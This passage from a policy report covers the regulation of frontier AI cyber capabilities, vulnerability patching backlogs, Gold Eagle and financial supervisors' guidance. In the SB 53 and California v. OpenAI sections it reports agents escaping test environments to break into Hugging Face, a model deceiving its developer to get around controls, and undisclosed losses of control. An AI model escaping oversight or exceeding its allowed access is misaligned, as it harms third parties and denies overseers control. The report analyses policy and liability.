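At the same hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoided the voluntary route in Executive Order 14409. A developer that hears this from the official who runs export controls will probably treat the testing as compulsory. Lutnick used similar language when Fable returned, saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

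The power applies only when a foreigner is involved, so a company that could verify its users' nationality could have kept selling Fable to every American, including criminals. It is also no use against a Chinese open-weight model. Within those limits, officials have broad discretion, which creates a risk of abuse. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that governments can use model reviews and export controls to punish uncooperative companies as well as to protect the public. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. There is no proof that the order was meant as punishment, but officials issued it by private letter and gave few reasons, which made the suspicion hard to rebut.

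### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes the most demanding permanent duties on developers. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the European market. A model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as systemic-risk models.

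Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and evaluate it, including through adversarial testing. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how to meet these requirements. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

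The Code requires every signatory to assess these models for four risks, one of which is cyber offence. This risk includes making large attacks easier for unskilled people and automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Before putting a model on the market, the company must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, withhold or restrict the model. It normally has to involve outside evaluators, and it must send a report to the Commission's AI Office. If the model is later involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company has five days to make a first report.

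A developer does not need the EU AI Office's permission to launch a model, but since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand access to the model, test it, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum would be €600 million.

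The Act is weaker on models that developers use only internally. It largely exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, so its main duties probably did not apply to the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. The state does not set the tests or the level of risk a company may accept.

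SB 53 covers hacking only narrowly. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack counts if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The law also covers models that give people expert help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, but not models that give expert help with hacking. The intruder in the Mexican case directed Claude throughout, so his campaign would probably have fallen outside the definition however much damage he had done.

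SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models, which the EU's law mostly does not. Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from that use and regularly send the state a summary. They must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Hugging Face break-in probably did not qualify as a critical safety incident, since nobody was hurt. The closest category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but this counts only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

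New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance supervisor, which already has cybersecurity rules for financial firms. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar ban, in 2024.

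| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^25 training operations, or designation | Over 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Largely the same as California |
| Duty on cyber misuse | Assess and reduce systemic risk; Code names cyber offence | Publish and follow a framework covering catastrophic autonomous cyberattacks | Similar to California |
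| Enforcer | Commission's AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general, with an office in the financial regulator |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force; fines possible since August | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Evaluation before release? | Yes, by the developer | Indirectly, through the developer's own framework | Indirectly, as in California |
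| Restricted access? | Only if the risk requires it; the Office can ask for it | No | No |

All three laws base their thresholds on the computing power used in training because it is easy to measure. But it is a rough guide to hacking ability, partly because better surrounding software can improve that ability without further training. A threshold based on hacking test scores would be more accurate, but it would give developers a reason to keep those scores low.

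### Proposals

Some members of Congress want to go further than the states. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit their most advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. A company that released such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, but the bill does not require models to pass the tests. The Remote Access Security Act would instead supply the legal basis that the June order may have lacked.

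Trump and many in the industry want fewer rules. They favour federal pre-emption, which would override state laws so that developers face a single national standard or none. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. The Federal Communications Commission has explored whether it could use its own powers to override state AI laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and 23 others objected (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). Pre-emption without a federal replacement would remove the only American statutes written specifically for frontier developers, but leave the export powers in place.

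The EU's AI Office has the right to test models but can't make much use of it without more people who know how to attack a network. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with evaluating models, a small sum compared with what the developers spend, and one of the contracts was for cyber offence.

Britain has the expertise to oversee AI developers but not the legal power. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but AISI still depends on those companies' consent. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not change this, because it is aimed at essential services and their suppliers, including data centres.

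China already has something close to approval before release. Since August 2023, companies offering the public an AI service that could influence opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Those checks concentrate on forbidden content, which limits their protection against other dangers, and they apply to services offered inside China. They did not stop Moonshot from releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download.

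### Should release need approval?

Under mandatory approval, a developer could not release a covered model until a public authority had agreed. The main argument for this is that a company with a product to sell usually makes the decision now. OpenAI made its own judgment about whether Astra was Critical, as Anthropic did about whether Fable's safeguards were ready. Releasing an open-weight model is also irreversible, so an authority that can act only afterwards would be too late.

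Anthropic supports part of this argument. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic repeated the request for a transparent statutory process in its complaint about the June order. Its support for regulation deserves some suspicion, because a large developer can afford compliance better than its rivals can. Still, the company asked for this power while objecting to the government's use of it in the same statement, and opposing such powers altogether would have been easier.

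Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch models on and off, Congress should write the standards and the procedure. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, argues on more commercial grounds in Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations* that the longer American companies have to wait for a system that lets them release models widely, the more likely China is to catch up. Both assume that the realistic alternative to a formal process is more letters like Lutnick's, and the events of June support them.

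One serious practical objection is that an authority would need to know what counts as safe enough, and nobody can yet define that. If officials demanded safeguards that nobody could get around, they would probably approve nothing. Anthropic made this point about the June order, which it thought would halt all new releases if officials applied the same standard to every company. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. An approval system would need a scale like this, preferably one not written only by the companies it would apply to.

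Delay also harms defenders. The think tank CEPA argues that the June order hurt defenders more than attackers. The 18 days of export controls took up roughly an eighth of the five-month head start that Mythos 5 gave selected defenders. The order did not touch Anthropic's earlier models, and many American members had Mythos 5 back after two weeks, so the actual loss was smaller. But a slow authority could easily waste several months. Letting vetted defenders use a model while officials decide on its general release would avoid most of this harm.

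Foreign competition is the hardest objection to answer. If Britain or the United States refused to approve a model, a similar one from China could be available to download within six months. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that US export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but think the country can regulate AI at home without stifling competition. Their argument is persuasive for testing and security rules, which are worth having whatever China does. It is less persuasive for a long ban on a particular model, because after a few months only law-abiding customers would still lack its abilities.

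The sceptics include Kessler, who told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* comes from a supporter of earlier attempts at AI oversight, but it attacks the June order because export control was the "least answerable instrument" available. On this view, the authority should have to give reasons and meet a deadline, and courts should be able to overturn its decisions. A power to block a particular model on those terms would answer most of the arguments for requiring approval, without making every developer seek permission. It would still not cover models that a company never intends to release.

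### California's suit against OpenAI

Liability can reach those models because it depends on who caused the harm, not on whether a product was on sale. On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco over the attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The case is not based on SB 53.

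Bonta's lawyers argue that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". They allege that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively, removed their safeguards for testing, put them in an environment with exploitable weaknesses, and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The deception claim is based on the company's assurances of strict control, which they say this conduct contradicted. According to the complaint, as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

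OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also cited the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published since July. Anthropic and Meta did have similar accidents, which may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but this does not rebut the charge that it misled the public about those precautions.

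The nuisance claim looks harder to win. The agents entered one outside company's servers and reached five customer datasets, which is a serious intrusion but not obviously an injury to a whole community. Bonta therefore has to rely largely on the risk of worse harm in the future. In his press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he objects to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. It is unclear whether a judge would accept that a risk on this scale is already a nuisance.

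The fines could be trivial or much larger, depending on how a court counts violations. The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would together owe up to $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person misled, which could produce a far larger sum against a company with hundreds of millions of users. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

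OpenAI probably has more to fear from the court orders Bonta is seeking. A judge could require particular precautions whenever the company tests a dangerous model, and punish it for contempt if it didn't take them. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage the risks of using their models internally, but lets them choose the precautions. Other states are also pressing OpenAI for answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), so a victory for Bonta would probably bring more suits.

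## Repairing software faster

The rules on AI developers don't fix flaws in the software that banks already run. Somebody has to write a patch, and then thousands of users have to install it. AI has sped up the search for flaws far more than the repairs. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them.

### From candidate to installed patch

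Suppose Anthropic's scanning, rather than a human researcher, finds the flaw in the mortgage bank's payslip library. Claude adds it to a list of candidates that nobody has checked. This step now takes little effort. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) showed 37,966 candidates on 2 November.

One of six outside security firms then has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about one in six of the total, and confirmed 94% of those as real. That rate somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, since it includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix because attackers can't normally reach the code. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits the pace.

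A confirmed flaw may still have to wait before it is reported to maintainers. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by this route, partly because Anthropic and its partners lacked the capacity to report more. When the payslip report goes out, the two volunteers receive it privately, with a suggested patch if Claude has produced one. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to trying to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports.

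The volunteers have to understand the flaw and change the code without breaking other companies' programs. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it is a poor guide to how long the rest will take. Some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down because they needed more time.

The bank's eleven days begin only when the patch is out. If the library is part of a product the bank bought, the bank must also wait for the product's maker to issue an update. A very large number of devices can need such updates. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, that would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. The maintainers have patched wolfSSL, but each device stays vulnerable until it gets the new version.

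AI helps most when one organisation controls the whole process of finding and fixing flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos. At that time, Anthropic knew of only 97 patches for the flaws it had reported to open-source projects. Most of the difference is probably because the customers had paid staff fixing their own code.

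### How much gets fixed

By 22 May, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. A Reuters report summarised in BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws* counts over 100,000 flaws found between April and July, apparently of every severity. There is no public count of how many of these the partners have repaired.

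The open-source figures are more complete. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the first published totals, which make a comparison possible.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
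| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Each month over those five and a half months, maintainers received about 650 reports and released about 100 patches. They patched a somewhat larger share of the serious flaws than of the rest, at least at first. By 22 May they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported, leaving 86% open.

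Not every open report is a real vulnerability, and most of the 5,087 went out without outside review. In October Anthropic also started OSS Scanner, a service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they had received through it. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine.

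The curl figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the harshest assessment of the project so far. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, traced 442 publicly numbered vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used only two. It also counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings, with only 15 of them new since early September.

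This criticism is partly fair, because the ledger and the dashboard don't match, and Anthropic would be more convincing if they did. The claim that repairs had nearly stopped is mistaken, since the dashboard's count of patches rose from 421 to 629 between VulnCheck's September and November posts. VulnCheck also treats about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people found the flaws first, but the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic itself had listed twice. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the public count leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch in their own products. The small number of exploited flaws is partly what a successful programme would produce, since the aim is to fix flaws before attackers use them.

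In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost nothing had a patch and objected that the public had to take Anthropic's word for the rest. The ledger partly answers that objection. For each undisclosed finding, it shows a hash, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the company hasn't changed them. Until then, outsiders can see severity ratings for the flaws that Anthropic has reported, but not which programs contain them.

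### Shorter deadlines

A researcher who finds a software flaw usually gives the maker a deadline to fix it and publishes the details when the deadline passes. Otherwise the maker could leave the flaw unfixed indefinitely, and customers wouldn't know to protect themselves. The usual deadline has been 90 days.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cuts the company's disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, for reports made from 1 January 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, explained that the deadline was shortened because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. Keeping a flaw secret gives little protection if several people can easily find it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts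 Are Starting to Trickle In*, provides some evidence that this happens, having found 18 flaws in the ledger that had a patch before Anthropic reported them.

If Anthropic reported the payslip flaw as serious on 4 January 2027 and the volunteers didn't reply, it would try to bring in an outside coordinator after 19 January and publish on 3 February. If the volunteers were making progress and asked for more time, Anthropic could extend the deadline to 17 February. If criminals were already using the flaw, the first deadline would be 11 January. Once a patch is out, Anthropic would generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, down from 45, so the bank's eleven days would fit within the wait. An attacker could still study the patch in the meantime.

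Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, is shortening its disclosure deadline more gradually. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that the deadline will be 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028.

Short deadlines suit companies with security staff, but two volunteers with dozens of reports may not finish a patch before the flaw becomes public. Anthropic allows exceptions for unusually complex repairs, and IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese news article, mentions critical infrastructure and changes to technical standards as examples. But the article also says that Anthropic will give serious flaws already past the old 90-day limit one more month before it starts publishing them. More than 4,000 reports were open in November, so banks could learn in January of many flaws that they have no patch for.

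### When patches arrive faster than a bank can install them

Organisations were already falling behind on installing patches before Mythos. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures published in 2026 by the telecoms company Verizon. Attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches, making it the most common method for the first time. Stolen or misused login details accounted for 13%. In 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the critical vulnerabilities on a list kept by CISA, down from 38% the year before.

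Slow patching cannot explain all of the 31% of breaches, because some of the attackers will have used zero-days, for which no patch existed. The fall from 38% to 26% could mean that organisations had more to fix, rather than that they worked more slowly. Either way, they had little spare capacity when AI began to add to the work. Epoch AI found a spike in the vulnerabilities published by 21 notable software makers and projects, and thinks at least part of it is almost certainly because flaws have become easier to find. In July Microsoft fixed a record 570 vulnerabilities in one monthly release, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned organisations to expect a surge in patches.

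In a hypothetical example, a large bank learns of 400 serious flaws in its systems every month but has the staff to fix only 250, so its backlog grows by 150 a month and reaches 1,800 after a year. If the bank fixes flaws in the order they arrive, one that arrives then will wait about seven months (1,800 divided by 250).

Suppose that 40 of each month's 400 flaws are on systems that anyone can reach from the internet. If the bank ignores this when it chooses what to fix, it will fix about 25 of them and leave 15 open. If it ranks flaws by exposure, it will fix all 40 first and still have time for 210 of the others.

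| After | Total backlog | Exposed flaws open, no ranking | Exposed flaws open, ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 150 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 months | 900 | 90 | 0 |
| 12 months | 1,800 | 180 | 0 |

Ranking changes which flaws an outside attacker can reach, but it doesn't shrink the backlog. If an employee gives away a password, an intruder can get inside the bank's systems and use the remaining 1,800 flaws to go further, so the bank also needs internal barriers and good monitoring. Ranking fails if more than 250 exposed flaws appear in a month, or if the bank doesn't know which of its systems contain the flawed software.

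Prioritizing repairs also fails if every flaw looks urgent. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. A bank that sorted its work by Claude's ratings would put nearly everything at the top of its list. Maintainers know the code better, but they can't know whether a particular bank has connected the software to the internet.

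### Gold Eagle

Executive Order 14409 also called for a clearing house, a central body to coordinate finding and repairing vulnerabilities. The order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days, until 2 July, to form it with the NSA and CISA, in consultation with the national cyber director. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to the law firm Steptoe.

The order tells the clearing house to stop organisations from unknowingly scanning the same software, to find vulnerabilities itself and to confirm that they are real. It should also decide which repairs matter most and help distribute the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily, and Gold Eagle cannot force them to write a patch or force a bank to install one. The White House describes it as working with "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government",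 so it did not come with new money either.

Officials have made few details of Gold Eagle public, and the government did not name the infrastructure companies involved (Stanciuc, 2026). The programme is believed to be planning to receive reports of flaws through VINCE, an existing system that the government runs with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (Muncaster, 2026). It covers critical infrastructure in general, but the Treasury's remarks suggest that financial institutions will get early attention, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2026).

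The government argues that AI lets many organisations search the same code at once, which wastes effort if nobody coordinates them. Suppose a bank, a cloud company and a federal agency all found the payslip flaw in the same week. The volunteers would have to read and compare three reports, unless a clearing house could give them a single confirmed one. The government could then also tell other banks that this flaw deserved attention before the rest of their backlog. Officials also promise speed and speak of a "wartime footing".

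Security practitioners mostly doubt that Gold Eagle will speed up repairs. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Muncaster that it "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck", because coordination doesn't provide more engineers or more time to install fixes. Justin Beals, who founded the compliance company Strike Graph, said the announcement described only how guidance would reach defenders, not who would make sure they acted on it. Gunter Ollmann of the security firm Cobalt was more positive, because duplicate scanning takes up time that analysts could spend on repairs, but he wanted to know how the AI models rank severity and who takes part. The experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

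That more modest purpose would justify the programme. In the invented example, better ranking removed every exposed flaw from the backlog without extra engineers. Gold Eagle could tell banks which flaws attackers are using now, which a bank can't easily work out alone. It is much less likely to increase the number of patches, and the order's plans for distributing them go beyond what a voluntary body can deliver. Some software makers may also hesitate to report unpatched flaws to a group that includes the NSA, whose work involves breaking into foreign networks.

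Few results have been reported so far. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, the White House said in its announcement that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in and ranking vulnerabilities from several industries. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) adds that it was coordinating checks on them. But there are no public figures for how many flaws it has handled, how many duplicates it has removed or how many repairs followed. Anthropic's figures are flawed, but outsiders can use them to see where reports pile up.

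### Orders to federal agencies

CISA can give orders only to federal civilian agencies, through binding operational directives. The June order required CISA to release directives and other guidance by 2 July. These were meant to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, expand government programmes that offer AI-based defensive tools, and make such tools easier to get for states, cities and operators of critical infrastructure. A private bank can use the guidance and perhaps the tools, but it doesn't have to follow the directives.

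CISA already sets compulsory deadlines through its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. Federal agencies must fix each one by a given date. This is a sensible way to rank repairs, because it relies on what attackers do rather than on a model's predictions. But the catalogue has grown to more than 1,600 entries, and Krell says that agencies are missing the deadlines. A legal duty can make an agency do a repair sooner, but if the agency doesn't have enough staff, its other work will be delayed.

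On 15 July, CISA, the NSA, the British and Dutch national cyber security centres and a Japanese coordination body published guidance on how to handle vulnerability reports, according to Inside Privacy. The guidance is voluntary, and is probably more useful to a software company without a reporting procedure than to the payslip volunteers, who know what to do with a report but lack the time.

### When a patch causes the outage

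Banks test patches because a bad one can do as much damage as an attacker. In July 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update for its security software to customers everywhere at once. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

How long to test a patch depends on how quickly attackers can act. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the mortgage bank could install the library patch after one day or after the usual eleven, and that the ten extra days of testing would cut the chance of breaking the mortgage site from 5% to 1%. If attackers need three weeks to build an exploit, waiting adds almost no risk of a break-in, and the bank should test. If AI gives them a 1% chance of getting in on each of those ten days, waiting raises the risk of a break-in by nearly ten percentage points and lowers the risk of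 an outage by only four. The bank should then install the patch early, since stolen customer files are usually worse than a site that is down for a morning.

If outsiders can't reach a system and the daily chance of a break-in is only 0.1%, waiting ten more days adds about 1% to the risk, and full testing becomes the better choice. A single deadline would therefore be wrong for many patches. Banks also have options between patching in one day and waiting eleven. They can install a patch on a few machines first, keep the old version ready in case something breaks, or switch off payslip uploads until the tests are done.

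Banks normally install patches during maintenance windows, agreed periods such as a Sunday night when few customers will notice an interruption. A bank that finds a serious flaw on Monday would then be exposed for six days, even if the patch needed no testing. The Institute of International Finance, a trade association for large financial firms, argues that AI shifts the trade-off in favour of faster patching, even outside these windows. According to Crisanto and colleagues, it concludes that people should accept more planned downtime and regard it as evidence of good security practice, not as an operational failure.

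The Institute's argument is a good one, although it speaks for banks, which would naturally like more forgiveness when their services are unavailable. A bank that expects criticism for every interruption has a reason to postpone repairs, because customers immediately notice an hour without online banking but may never notice a flaw left open for a week. The tolerance would need limits, or a bank could describe any badly managed outage as maintenance. The bank should have to announce the interruption where it safely can, keep it short and show which flaw made it necessary. Operators of payment systems that run around the clock would also have to keep a second system working while they patch the first, because other firms can't wait over a weekend for their money.

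## What financial supervisors ask firms to do

Supervisors began sending firms guidance on frontier AI in April 2026. By September, Crisanto and colleagues had listed responses from authorities in eleven jurisdictions, though some were only speeches or task forces. Most of the written guidance interprets rules that firms already had to follow. The documents cover much the same subjects and differ mainly in how specific their instructions are.

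### Who has written to whom

The most formal demand is in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter dated 7 July to the chief executives of the eurozone's most important banks. Claudia Buch chairs the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), which oversees these banks directly. She gave each bank until 31 October to submit an action plan with measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. The EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities are working with national supervisors on common expectations for other financial firms, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026).

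Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) took a gentler approach. Its April bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mostly lists measures that institutions "can consider".

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which checks the soundness of banks, insurers and pension funds, wrote to all of them on 30 April. APRA (2026) dealt mainly with firms' own use of AI but also told them to strengthen their defences. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which licenses financial services firms, followed on 8 May with its *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026). In June and July the two supervisors held nine roundtables with people from more than 380 organisations. APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), published in August, collects lessons from the roundtables and adds a checklist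 for boards.

Britain's FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued their joint statement on 15 May. New York's Department of Financial Services sent two letters on 21 May, one about frontier AI and one about any period of heightened cyber threat, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). Japan's Financial Services Agency and central bank jointly issued the *Request Regarding “Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions”* (2026) on 22 May. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority sent *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) to every bank on 2 June. The city's securities regulator sent a circular to brokers and crypto trading platforms the same day, according to Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled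 Cyber Threats* (2026).

American federal supervisors have written less. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which oversees national banks, warned in its spring risk report that AI makes attacks faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. The agency recommended stronger logins and prompt patching, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. For the Federal Reserve, Crisanto and colleagues list only a speech and congressional testimony by Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision. She wants banks to keep some flexibility in how they adopt AI.

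| Authority | Date (2026) | Addressees | Most specific demand | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: OSFI | April | Institutions it supervises | Phishing-resistant logins and cryptographic checks on internal messages | None |
| Australia: APRA | 30 April | Banks, insurers, pension funds | Map the whole AI supply chain, including suppliers' suppliers | None |
| Australia: ASIC | 8 May | Licensed financial firms, market participants | Discuss the letter at the board; consider the problems daily patching would bring | "Now" |
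| UK: FCA, Bank of England, Treasury | 15 May | Regulated firms and market infrastructures | Identify and monitor outside software, including open-source libraries | None |
| New York: Department of Financial Services | 21 May | Banks, insurers, money transmitters and others it licenses | Verify identity strictly before anyone registers a new login device | None |
| Japan: Financial Services Agency, Bank of Japan | 22 May | Financial institutions | Top managers to consider suspending services themselves | "Short-term" |
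| Hong Kong: HKMA | 2 June | All banks | Improve the separate third data backup, or reconsider not having one | None |
| Eurozone: Buch, for the ECB | 7 July | Chief executives of significant banks | Submit an action plan | 31 October |
| Australia: APRA and ASIC | August | Boards and executives | Settle shutdown and recovery decisions before an incident | None |

### Board knowledge and decisions

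In late 2025 APRA examined a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds. It found that many directors did not yet know enough about AI to challenge their managers, and that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations. It now expects directors to understand AI well enough to set strategy and question what they hear. ASIC told firms to put its letter before the board and the risk committees, which is probably the easiest request in this guidance to check.

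ASIC also wants boards to see evidence, such as test results and audit findings, and to receive reports on how well controls work, "not just activity". At the mortgage bank, a slide showing that staff installed 900 patches last month would report only activity. The directors would learn more from seeing how many hours serious flaws on public-facing systems stayed unfixed and whether a hired tester could still break in.

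In their joint statement, the FCA, the Bank and the Treasury ask firms to take account of outdated systems, which their makers no longer patch, when deciding what to invest in, and to consider whether they have suitable insurance. Buch wants management to check that budgets, staffing and tools are sufficient for faster patching, and to update the bank's risk appetite, its formal statement of how much risk it will accept. She also suggests that banks think about "origination policies", which probably means considering a borrower's own exposure to cyber attack before lending to it.

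The most useful advice is about decisions a board can make before an incident, such as who may shut down a service, which systems to restore first and what to tell customers. APRA and ASIC call it a priority gap if a key decision would be "debated for the first time during an incident". Participants at their roundtables thought unclear authority could do as much harm as a technical weakness.

Japan goes furthest on shutting down services. Its authorities asked top managers to consider suspending services or IT systems on their own initiative if they could no longer defend them, according to MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. A board would have to turn this into limits that staff can apply at night. For example, it might let the head of technology close the mortgage site for two days without approval, but require the chief executive's consent before stopping card payments.

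### Finding and fixing flaws

A bank can't patch software it doesn't know it has. OSFI therefore suggests keeping an up-to-date inventory of the technology behind critical operations, and Buch adds third-party software and open-source components. For the mortgage bank, this means recording the payslip library as well as the product that contains it. Many firms list the products they bought but not the libraries inside them, so this would be new and tedious work for them.

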